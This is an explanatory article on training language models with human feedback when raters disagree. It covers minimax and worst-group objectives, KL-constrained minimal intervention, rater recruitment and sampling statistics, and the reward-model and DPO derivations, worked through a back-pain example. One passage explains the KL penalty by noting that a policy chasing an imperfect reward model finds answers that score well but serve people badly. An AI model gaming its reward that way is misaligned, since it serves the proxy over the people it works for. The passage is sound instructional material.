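# Training language models on human feedback: minimax and minimal-intervention objectives for serving stakeholders who disagree

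## The task and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. Companies that build chat assistants use it, together with other methods, to turn a model that continues text into one that people find helpful. The method works best where people agree about what a good answer looks like. Where they disagree, somebody has to decide whose judgements count and how to combine conflicting ones. Developers make this decision even if they give it no thought, because any way of fitting one model to conflicting data favours some people's judgements over others'.

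Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, survey research that treats training on feedback from people who disagree as a problem in social choice theory, the mathematical study of combining many people's preferences into a collective decision. Such research has produced several rival objectives. Some prioritize the group the assistant serves worst, and others favor a model that no alternative would beat in a vote. Separate research aims to improve the model while changing it as little as possible.

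### Why predicting text is not enough

A language model first learns from a very large body of text by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out that predicting the next token of a web page differs from the objective of following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. The paper introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT.

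The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pretrained version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, outputs George W. Bush's name and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and the calendar properties of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, outputs Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

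Imitating good examples accounts for part of that difference. A developer can show the model many questions with well-written answers, and it will learn the format. But much of what people want from an answer is hard to write down as a rule, and people are far better at recognising acceptable behaviour than at describing it, as Halpern and colleagues note. Asking people which of two answers is better uses that ability. Lambert adds that comparisons give the model examples of what to avoid, which demonstrations alone do not.

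In the InstructGPT work, raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Raters who had contributed no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had, but Ouyang and colleagues called this test preliminary and said that broader groups of users needed more study.

### The stages

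The standard procedure has four stages. The figures are for InstructGPT and are small by current standards.

1. Supervised fine-tuning. People write good answers to sample prompts, and the developer trains the pretrained model to imitate them. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Comparisons. The fine-tuned model produces several answers to the same prompt, and a person judges which is better. OpenAI collected rankings of answers for about 33,000 prompts.
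3. Reward model. The developer trains a second model to predict those judgements. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score.
4. Policy training. The assistant answers a further set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty discourages the assistant from drifting too far from where it started.

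In practice, developers rarely run these stages only once. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they keep updating the preference data, the reward models and the safety policies. Some methods, the best known being direct preference optimization (DPO), skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on the comparisons. Preference training is also now only one part of the training that follows pretraining. Lambert lists it alongside reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and describes newer recipes in which developers train specialist models and then merge their skills into one model. Disagreement between people matters most in preference training, because whether a mathematical answer is correct doesn't depend on who judges it.

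The usual four-stage list does not show where conflicting judgements are combined into one verdict. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) treats this as a separate step between collecting the judgements and training the reward model. At this step a developer may, for instance, take a majority vote on each pair of answers. If the developer only pools the data, the judgements are combined during reward model training, because the model has to give each answer a single score.

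### Raters, users, stakeholders and the developer

Training a language model on human preferences involves several groups of people. Raters supply the judgements used in training. Users type prompts and read the answers. Stakeholders are all the people whose preferences the assistant ought to serve, whether or not anyone asked them. They include users, and may include people who never use the system but are affected by it. The developer chooses the raters and writes their instructions.

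Ouyang and colleagues openly described whose preferences shaped their model. Their raters were about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, who agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The researchers wrote the rating instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room, so their own preferences also influenced the data. OpenAI's customers supplied most of the prompts, and their interests can differ from those of the people who use their products. For example, a company may want people to spend as long as possible on its platform, which those people may not want for themselves. The researchers concluded that the procedure had aligned the model to a particular group of people, and that nobody could train a system that matched everyone's preferences at once.

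The developer's influence can change what a judgement means, so it deserves more attention than it usually gets. Coyne distinguishes three possible roles for raters. They may act as an extension of the developer, applying its standards to cases it has no time to examine. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or, as a representative sample of the public, they may have some authority of their own to help decide how the system behaves.

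The wording of the task influences which role raters take. A rater asked "Which best fits company policy?" is being asked to guess the developer's view. A rater asked "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" is being asked to report what others think, and one asked "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" is given part of the decision about what the system may produce.

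How to treat disagreement between raters depends on whether they extend the developer's judgement or represent the public. In the first case, at least one of two raters who differ must be wrong, so averaging out the difference is reasonable. In the second, the difference is part of what the developer set out to learn. The case for objectives that protect minorities or seek broad acceptance depends mostly on this second view.

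### A running example

Suppose someone asks an assistant, "My back has hurt for two weeks. Should I keep going to the gym?" The assistant can give one of three answers. Answer A bluntly says yes, but with lighter weights. Answer B gives a balanced account of the reasons for and against going. Answer C urges caution and refers the person to a doctor. The users fall into two groups with different tastes, and the numbers in this example are fictional.

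| | A: blunt advice | B: balanced explanation | C: caution and referral | Under the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for group 1 (80% of users) | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.73 |
| Utility for group 2 (20% of users) | 0.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.38 |
| Average over all users | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| Probability in the reference policy | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | |

A *policy*, written π, describes the assistant as a probability distribution over answers to each prompt. "Always give B" is a policy, and so is "give A half the time and C half the time".

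The *reference policy*, written π_ref, is the model before preference training, usually after supervised fine-tuning. In the example, it gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

*Utility* measures how much a stakeholder gains from an answer. For example, B has a utility of 0.7 for a member of group 1. A policy's utility for a group is the average utility of its answers, weighted by how often it gives each one. The reference policy's utility is therefore 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.73 for group 1 and, by the same calculation, 0.38 for group 2. Weighting the groups by size gives an average utility of 0.8 × 0.73 + 0.2 × 0.38 = 0.66.

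Answer A has the highest average, 0.80, but it is the worst of the three for group 2. Whether that is acceptable depends on the objective. Halpern and colleagues call the average "utilitarian welfare" and show what it leaves out with two hypothetical answers, one worth 2 to everybody and the other worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but someone who cares about equality would choose the first. Averaging also requires the moral and practical assumption that 1.0 means the same for both groups, which we can't check with any number of comparisons.

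A *comparison* is one rater's choice of the better of two answers to the same prompt, such as a member of group 1 choosing A over B. It records which answer the rater chose, but not how much better they thought it was. Group 1 values A 0.3 more than B and 0.9 more than C, but choosing A over either one is recorded only as a win for A. Raters also make mistakes, and the usual statistical models account for this by assuming that choices become more reliable as the gap grows. Even so, *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) shows that comparisons do not carry enough information to maximise the average utility of a varied population perfectly.

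A more basic worry is that a recorded choice may not express a preference at all. People asked about something they have never considered often make up an answer on the spot. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for signs of this in two RLHF datasets and found that removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The utilities in the running example are known by assumption, but in a real project the developer sees only the choices.

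*KL divergence*, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a single prompt it is

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) ln [π(y) / π_ref(y)],

where the sum runs over the answers y and the result is in units called nats. Moving from the reference policy to one that always gives A costs ln(1/0.5), or about 0.69 nats. Always giving C costs more, about 1.61 nats, because the reference policy seldom gives it. A modest shift, to probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, costs only 0.04.

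Developers keep an eye on this quantity because the reward model is an imperfect stand-in for what people want, and a policy that chases its score too hard tends to find answers that score well and serve people badly. The usual training objective is therefore the expected score minus β times the KL divergence. The number β is the KL penalty, and a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. (Conventions differ: Halpern and colleagues put the reciprocal in the same place, so that in their survey a larger β lets the model move further.)

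### Two meanings of minimax

A minimax objective, also written max-min, selects the option whose worst outcome is as good as possible. Researchers in preference training use the term for two different worst cases.

In the first, the worst case is a group of people. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, take from social choice theory the egalitarian rule, which judges an arrangement by how the worst-off fare, and train a model to maximise the lowest score that any group gives it. Leaving the KL penalty aside, the objective is

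max over π of [min over groups g of U_g(π)],

where U_g(π) is the policy's utility for group g. Under the reference policy in the example the worst-served group is group 2, at 0.38, and the aim is to raise that minimum. The size of a group plays no part in the formula.

In the second, the worst case is a rival policy. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat training as a game between two policies. Each produces an answer, a rater drawn from the population says which is better, and the better answer wins. Writing P(π ≻ π′) for the chance that π wins, the objective is

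max over π of [min over rivals π′ of P(π ≻ π′)].

The solution is a *minimax winner*, also called a von Neumann winner or maximal lottery, which is a policy that no other policy beats in more than half of comparisons. No policy can guarantee a win rate above one half, because it would tie with a copy of itself. But there is always a policy that guarantees one half, even when majority preferences run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, because a policy can choose randomly among answers.

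The two objectives can conflict. Whether a policy is unbeaten depends on how many raters prefer its responses, so a large and consistent enough majority decides the result. In the example, if raters are representative of the users and choose without error, 80% of them prefer A to either alternative. A policy that always gives A is then unbeaten, and group 2 gets nothing from it.

### Minimal intervention

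"Minimal intervention" is an umbrella term for methods that meet some requirement about preferences while departing as little as possible from the reference policy, normally measured by KL divergence. In the example, the requirement might be that group 2's utility reach some minimum above 0.38. The method would then select, from the policies that meet this minimum, the one closest to the reference policy's probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

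Closely related designs swap the objective and the constraint. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes one that maximizes reward within a KL divergence limit fixed in advance. The ordinary KL penalty also trades reward against divergence, but it subtracts a multiple of the divergence from the reward instead of setting a limit.

Two papers from 2026 use similar terms for different ideas. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a technique that leaves the model's parameters untouched and adds small adjustments to its internal state while it writes an answer. The adjustments are chosen to raise a reward minus a penalty that approximates the KL divergence from the reference policy. This is a related approach, but it works with a single reward and does not address how to combine the wishes of people who disagree.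 The "minimal-intervention rule" in *Learning Agentic Policy from Action Guidance* (2026) concerns how little outside guidance a model needs, while learning to carry out tasks, to succeed often enough to learn from its attempts.

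## Choosing who gives the judgements, and how many people to ask

Every training objective depends on the preferences that raters express, so a worst-group method can't protect a group with no raters. Similarly, a policy that wins every vote among the raters may lose a vote among users. Before training, a developer has to decide which population the raters represent, how to find raters, how much to ask of each one, what to tell them, what to record about them, and what to do when they disagree.

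### Which population, and how to reach it

A small, trained team suits a developer that wants raters to apply the developer's standards. OpenAI found InstructGPT's roughly 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, and Ouyang and colleagues kept the team small so that they could stay in close contact with it. They also screened candidates, partly by checking how often each candidate flagged the same texts as sensitive and ranked answers in the same way as the researchers did, with a soft cutoff at 75% agreement. Such a test excludes people who misread the task, but also people who understood it and disagreed with the researchers. It isn't clear that the screening made the panel more consistent. The screened raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time, compared with 77.3% for a second group from the same vendors who took no test. Of the 19 raters who answered a survey about themselves,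 three-quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each.

A developer that wants to represent the public needs something closer to an opinion poll. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants. In the UK and the US, they matched about 300 people per country to the census on age, gender and ethnicity, which lets a researcher draw conclusions about each country. Elsewhere they ran 33 national studies, with quotas that gave each world region a similar number of places. These quotas made the sample broader, but the people recruited this way don't represent any particular population. Everyone in the dataset spoke English, and the sample as a whole still leaned white, Western and educated.

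Meta's Community Alignment dataset is more multilingual, with 66% of its comparisons in languages other than English. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports collecting 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 raters in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. A subset of 2,215 raters is balanced on age, gender and ethnicity.

Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited a still larger panel for *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, though to rank 28 finished models rather than to train one. The panel had 23,404 people in the UK and the US, recruited across 22 strata defined by country, age, ethnicity and politics. Age divided people most. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model ranked first among Americans aged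 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons over 55. These differences are a reason for some unease about panels as young as InstructGPT's.

Even a perfectly representative sample of an assistant's users can poorly represent the people it will eventually affect. When OpenAI built InstructGPT, for example, most of its customers had come off a waiting list that began with its own employees.

### What chance does to a small panel

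Suppose a developer draws n raters at random from the users, and a group makes up a share p of those users. The chance that the panel contains nobody from the group is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

In the back-pain example, group 2 is 20% of users. The probability that a panel includes no one from group 2 is 0.8⁵ = 0.33 for a panel of 5 and 0.11 for a panel of 10. A panel of 40 will almost always include someone from a group of that size, but it has a 0.98⁴⁰ = 0.45 probability of including no one from a 2% group. A developer would need 149 people for a 95% chance of at least one rater from the 2% group, and one rater gives little evidence of what a group wants.

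Small panels can also over-represent group 2. In 5.8% of panels of five, group 2 has three or more seats (10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵). Most members of these panels prefer caution and referral over blunt advice, although four in five users prefer the reverse.

Using real ratings, Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew panels of 10, 20, 50 and 100 people from their census-matched samples, let each panel pick the model it rated highest, and checked how the wider population had rated that model. Smaller panels were more likely to pick a model the population liked less. The make-up of the panel mattered too. In the US, panels of 100 men did worse for the population than representative panels of the same size. Panels of 100 white people did slightly better than representative ones on the population's average rating, so a developer looking only at that average would have chosen them,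 even though non-white people fared worse under them. The panels chose among 21 existing models, so the experiment shows the direction of the effect but not its size in training.

All of this assumes random draws from the population. People who sign up for paid online tasks aren't a random sample of it, so the probabilities above are best cases.

### More people, or more comparisons from each

Hiring few raters and keeping them busy reduces training time, but the benefit is smaller than it looks because judgements from the same person resemble one another.

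Let n raters give m comparisons each, and suppose the developer wants to know how often people choose blunt answers over cautious ones. Write each choice as 1 or 0, with variance σ². Two choices by the same rater have correlation ρ, since someone who likes bluntness in one conversation tends to like it in the next. Choices by different raters are independent. Each choice then shares a rater with m − 1 others, and the average of all nm choices has variance

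(σ² / nm) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The average of N fully independent choices has variance σ²/N. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

N_eff = nm / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

With 40 raters, 1,000 comparisons each and ρ = 0.1, N_eff is 40,000 / 100.9, or about 396. Asking the same 40 people for more comparisons hardly helps, because N_eff can never exceed n/ρ, which is 400 here. If 400 people gave 100 comparisons each, the same total of 40,000 judgements would give an N_eff of about 3,670.

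The table shows the formula's results for three public datasets, based on counts from Zhang and colleagues. HH is the helpfulness and harmlessness data that Anthropic released in 2022.

| | Raters | Comparisons | Average per rater | Effective sample size if ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical panel | 40 | 40,000 | 1,000 | 396 |
| HH | 115 | 169,352 | 1,473 | about 1,140 |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 27,172 | 18 | about 10,000 |
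| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 233,319 | 65 | about 31,600 |

HH has six times as many comparisons as PRISM but, on this measure, about a ninth of the information. The calculation assumes that every rater in a dataset made the same number of comparisons, and uneven workloads would lower the figures.

The value ρ = 0.1 is an assumption, and the right value depends on the question. Raters hardly differ on whether an answer should be grammatical, so for that question ρ is close to zero and another comparison from the same person is worth nearly as much as one from a new rater. For questions of taste or politics, ρ could well be higher than 0.1. Many comparisons from one person are also useful for learning what that person likes. Community Alignment has a median of 67 comparisons per rater, against 19 for PRISM, so it is more useful for research on personalised models.

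Rankings add a second source of correlation. InstructGPT's raters ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Shuffling all the pairs as separate data points made the reward model overfit in a single pass over the data, so the researchers kept each prompt's pairs together in training.

### Reserving seats and reweighting

In stratified sampling, the developer divides the population into groups in advance and fixes how many raters to take from each, so that each group's representation isn't left to chance. A panel with eight seats for group 1 and two for group 2 will always include group 2. The developer may also give a small group more seats than its share of the population. This makes sense for worst-group training, which needs a decent estimate for every group. How many extra seats to give depends on for which groups errors matter most. *Who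 Should We Listen to More?* (2026) divides a shared budget for human feedback according to priorities that the developer has to state openly.

Reweighting corrects for an unrepresentative panel after the judgements are collected. Each rater gets a weight equal to their group's share of the population divided by its share of the panel. If group 2 has 10 of 100 raters instead of 20, its members get a weight of 0.20/0.10 = 2 and everyone else gets 0.80/0.90 = 0.89. If all of group 2 prefers B and everyone else prefers A, the unweighted panel favors A by 90 to 10, and the weighted panel gives the correct 80 to 20.

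The correction reduces precision. The usual formula for the effective number of raters is (Σw)²/Σw², which gives 90 here. With only two raters from group 2, their weight rises to 10 and the effective number falls to about 38, and a fifth of the result then depends on two people's idiosyncrasies. With no raters from group 2, the weight is undefined (0.20 divided by zero), and there are no answers to apply it to.

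Stratification doesn't solve this either, because it works only for groups that the developer thought of and was able to recruit. For legal reasons, OpenAI could not hire contractors on demographic criteria, so Ouyang and colleagues asked candidates for which groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. Pensioners on Prolific can fill a quota for pensioners, but they tell a developer little about pensioners who never go online. Petrova and colleagues combined strata, census weights and a statistical model that pulls estimates for groups with little data towards the overall average. This works well for a group with some raters, but for a group with none it amounts to assuming that its members are like everyone else.

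### What raters see, and what to record about them

The instructions raters receive can change their judgements as much as the choice of raters does. OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to put helpfulness first when they judged training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The same person could reasonably pick blunt advice about a bad back under the first rule and a referral under the second. Detailed rules make sense if raters are standing in for the developer. PRISM didn't define a good answer, because its purpose was to find out what people consider good. Its participants scored each answer on a slider that recorded a number from 1 to 100. Scores capture how much better one answer is than another, and researchers can turn them into rankings later, but one person's 70 may mean the same as another's 50.

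The choice of answers to compare gets less attention than the choice of people, but a poor choice of answers can cancel the benefit of a good sample. Zhang and colleagues had the polling company YouGov ask 15,000 people in five countries to choose among four answers to everyday prompts. Three of the answers deliberately expressed different values, such as secular or traditional ones. People's choices varied widely within every country. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts, and the values in the models' English answers matched only 41% of people's preferences. In 60 to 80% of cases, four answers from one model included none that leaned towards traditional values, or none that leaned towards what the researchers call survival values (economic and physical security). Someone who would prefer such an answer can't show it by choosing among those four. *Pluralistic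 Alignment in Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey of the field, draws the same conclusion about comparisons in general.

The running example has the same weakness. If the reference policy gave answer C only 1% of the time, and the developer drew both answers in each pair from it, about 2% of pairs would compare C with another answer. Group 2 could fill its quota and still have almost no chance to express its main preference. Zhang and colleagues found a simple remedy: asking one model for "four responses that represent diverse values". This raised the share of prompts with at least one traditional answer from 15% to 60%. In training experiments where an AI judge stood in for the raters, fine-tuned models went from barely learning a given set of values to beating the original model about 70 to 90% of the time. The team used this method to build Community Alignment.

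A developer can record nothing about each rater, only an anonymous identifier, or a full profile of traits. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) compares eight datasets with between 119 and 4,309 raters. All eight record gender, six record ethnicity and three record country of birth. Profiles reduce raters' privacy, but they let researchers check which groups are represented, apply weights and redraw the panel. For example, *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) selects representative panels by lot (sortition) from PRISM's raters, and notes that few public preference datasets are detailed enough for this.

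Demographic traits may also miss the division that matters. Groups 1 and 2 in the example differ in their taste for caution, which demographic data doesn't record. An identifier that links each person's judgements is enough to find such a pattern, provided that raters judge some of the same items. Community Notes, the system X uses to add context to posts, works this way. The Stanford textbook chapter *Aggregation* explains that the Community Notes model estimates the leaning of each rater and note from the ratings alone, subtracts the part of each rating that shared leanings explain, and selects notes that still score well. This favours notes that people on opposite sides both find helpful. On this evidence, developers should keep at least an identifier for each rater.

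### Keeping disagreement or voting it away

Reported agreement rates are fairly similar. In OpenAI's earlier work on summaries, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), raters agreed 72% of the time. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset about how AI agents handle personal information, reports 78.1% agreement on preferences between two responses. PRISM has no comparable figure because each of its prompts has only one rater.

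Raw agreement can overstate how consistent a panel's judgements are. PrivacyAlign's raters also marked responses that left out something they should have included, and agreed 75.8% of the time. But they marked only 16.5% of responses, and two people marking at random at that rate would agree 72% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.12 for these marks and 0.61 for the preferences.

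The bigger difficulty is that an agreement rate doesn't distinguish careless raters from raters who have different preferences. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 comparisons twice, three days apart, and preferred the same answer both times in 68% of them. Suppose each person picks the answer they really prefer with probability q, independently each time. They then repeat themselves with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is 0.68 when q = 0.8. Two such people with identical tastes would also agree only 68% of the time. The users in the running example never make mistakes but split 80 to 20 over A and B, so two of them picked at random agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2², which is again 0.68. Ten people are far too few to settle how noisy raters are in general, but repeating some questions takes little extra work and separates the two explanations, which adding more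 raters does not.

Majority voting treats rater error and real disagreement alike. If five raters share a taste and each errs 20% of the time, their majority errs 5.8% of the time. In the summary data, taking the majority of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. But if five reliable raters come from a population split 80 to 20, the same vote cuts the minority's share of the labels from 20% to 5.8%. Requiring consensus cuts that share further and also discards data. *MER 2026* (2026), a competition on recognising emotion in video, had three people judge each of 1,000 pairs of descriptions and kept only the 380 pairs with a consensus.

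Recording disagreement costs more money because each pair needs several raters. Most InstructGPT comparisons had one rater, for reasons of cost. That is a defensible use of a fixed budget because more pairs cover more topics, but the developer can't see which prompts people disagree on. The Community Alignment dataset is a compromise, with at least ten raters on 2,582 prompts and fewer on the rest. When several people rate the same pair, a developer can train on how their judgements are divided. Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, describe fitting a set of reward functions so that the share of functions preferring each answer matches the share of raters who preferred it. This requires neither the raters' identities nor predefined groups. Storing individual judgements is the safer default in any case, because a developer can take a vote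 later but can't recover the separate judgements from its result.

### Alternatives to paid raters

Clicks, thumbs-up buttons and other traces of use cost almost nothing to collect and come from real users with real problems, but they are harder to interpret than a considered judgement. The Stanford chapter gives the example of a smart pantry that records someone eating crisps whenever they are within reach and infers that the person prefers them to healthier food. An assistant trained on engagement could make the same mistake. The sample is also skewed, because heavy users and people who often press feedback buttons count for more, and people who gave up on the product are left out.

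AI raters are also cheap, and they can follow written principles. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model compares answers against a list of rules, so outsiders can read and criticise the standard instead of inferring it from thousands of judgements. The rater may still not apply the standard well. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) reports that three language models agreed with people about 70% of the time and with one another about 80% of the time. All three favoured whichever answer came second, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it in over 60% of cases. Models that resemble one another more than they resemble people are a poor substitute for a varied panel, and asking several of them adds less information than their number suggests. In the formula for effective sample size, a single AI rater has n = 1. With ρ = 0.1, a million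 of its comparisons are worth at most ten independent ones, and even that limit generously assumes that the rater is a random draw from the users.

*PLURAL* (2026) uses language models to turn survey answers from 100 people in each of 20 countries into invented prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response. The people surveyed didn't judge these responses, so each comparison is a model's prediction of what a person with their values would choose.

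Public-input exercises give people a say in the rules a model is trained to follow. For Collective Constitutional AI, in 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Anthropic then trained a model on a constitution built from the results. A few hundred votes on a principle can affect millions of answers, but people may endorse a principle in the abstract and dislike the answers it leads to.

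OpenAI started from concrete cases instead. In *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the US, each ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. A model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time, and the disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The figure is a little hard to interpret, because earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the model read the rules. OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec, adopted some, and deferred or rejected others after internal review. The participants therefore gave evidence more than they made decisions, and OpenAI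 did not check with them that the final proposals matched what they meant.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclose in 2026

Both companies now describe a mixture of sources. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 lists information from users, human trainers and researchers alongside public and licensed data. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) adds conversations from products such as ChatGPT (subject to users' privacy settings), synthetic data from OpenAI's own models, and data created by the company, its vendors and "experienced professionals". OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it revises its rules in light of deployment and public feedback, and that it is investing in exercises like collective alignment.

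Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, states more explicitly that the company uses preference data in reinforcement learning. It also lists user feedback sent through thumbs and feedback buttons, chats from users who allow it, synthetic data, and data from employees' use of unreleased models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 has a section on crowd workers and discusses the constitution the model is meant to follow.

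Neither training summary gives the number of raters, their countries, their instructions or how often they agreed, so an outsider can't work out which groups a current panel is likely to have missed, or how many independent judgements its comparisons amount to. OpenAI published most of these facts about InstructGPT in 2022.

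## Training a model on pooled judgements

Pooled training fits a single model to all the comparisons in a dataset and ignores who made them. OpenAI trained InstructGPT this way, and most methods designed for raters who disagree replace only one part of this procedure.

### Fitting the reward model

Write r(x, y) for the score that the reward model gives to answer y for prompt x. Raters supply choices, not scores, so the developer needs an assumption that connects the two. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, which makes the chance of preferring one answer to another a logistic function of the difference in their scores:

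P(y₁ ≻ y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that scores 1 point higher than the other wins 73% of comparisons, and one that scores 3 points higher wins 95%.

If raters choose according to their utilities, an answer's score is its utility multiplied by κ, the choice sharpness, which measures how reliably a rater picks the answer with higher utility. With κ = 5, a member of group 1 in the back-pain example would choose blunt advice (A) over the balanced explanation (B) with probability σ(5 × 0.3) = 0.82, and over a referral (C) with probability σ(5 × 0.9) = 0.99. Comparisons can't separate κ from the utilities, because a rater with strong preferences and a low κ can produce the same data as one with weak preferences and a high κ.

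The developer looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most likely. If answer y_w won a comparison and y_l lost, the loss is

−ln σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

and training minimises the average loss over all comparisons.

Suppose a half-trained reward model scores A at 0.4 and B at 0.6, and a rater then prefers A. The model gave that choice a probability of σ(−0.2) = 0.45, so the loss is −ln 0.45 = 0.80. Training raises A's score and lowers B's in proportion to the probability that the model gave to the wrong outcome, 0.55. With a step size of 1, the scores become 0.95 and 0.05, the probability of the rater's choice rises to 0.71, and the loss falls to 0.34. If the next rater prefers B, the loss on that comparison is 1.24 and the update pushes the scores back towards each other. (In a real network the scores share parameters, so each update also moves the scores of similar answers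 to other prompts.)

After many judgements on one pair of answers, training stops changing their scores when the predicted probability that each answer wins equals the share of judgements it won. If A wins 80% of them, its score ends up ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 higher than the other answer's. Like an agreement rate, this gap doesn't show whether the other 20% comes from different tastes or from mistakes.

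OpenAI made its reward model from the fine-tuned language model by replacing the last layer, which predicts the next token, with one that outputs a number. Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters even for the 175-billion-parameter assistant, because it saved computation and training at the larger size could be unstable. To test how well the reward models generalise to new raters, they split the raters into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of the held-out group's choices, against 72.4% for raters whose data they were trained on. Both figures are close to how often raters agreed with one another, so the models predicted a rater's choice nearly as well as another rater would have.

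The logistic curve is a convenient assumption, and real choices may not follow it. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, notes that the wrong curve can bias the inferred rewards and the policy trained on them, and develops methods that learn the curve from the data. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* notes that a learned reward can also be arbitrarily far from the true one, even when the loss is at its minimum, because comparisons leave out the size of a preference. For example, if every rater prefers A to B, the loss keeps falling as the gap between their learned rewards grows, so the final gap depends on when the developer stops training.

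### The objective and its solution

For one prompt, the usual objective (expected score minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy) is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / π_ref(y)].

The policy that maximises J has a simple formula, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the full derivation. Since r(y) equals β ln exp(r(y)/β), the two sums combine into one:

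J(π) = −β Σ π(y) ln{π(y) / [π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)]}.

The term in square brackets is almost a probability distribution over answers, except that it doesn't add up to 1. Dividing it by its total, Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β), gives

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Putting π* back into the objective leaves

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*).

Z does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π* itself.

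To try the formula on the running example, suppose the reward model gives each answer its average utility: 0.80 for A, 0.68 for B and 0.28 for C. (Comparisons would not usually produce exactly these scores, but they keep the arithmetic simple.) With β = 0.2:

| Policy | A | B | C | Expected score | KL divergence | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0 | 0.660 |
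| Always A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.661 |
| Solution π* | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.723 |

Always giving A is hardly better than leaving the model unchanged, because the penalty cancels nearly all of the gain. The solution gets most of the available score with about a quarter of the divergence.

Because the formula multiplies the reference policy's probabilities, an answer that the reference policy never gives keeps a probability of zero however high its score, as Kang (2026) notes in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*. Scores enter the formula only as r/β, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. At the same β, careful raters (with a high κ) therefore move the assistant further from the reference policy than careless raters with the same tastes.

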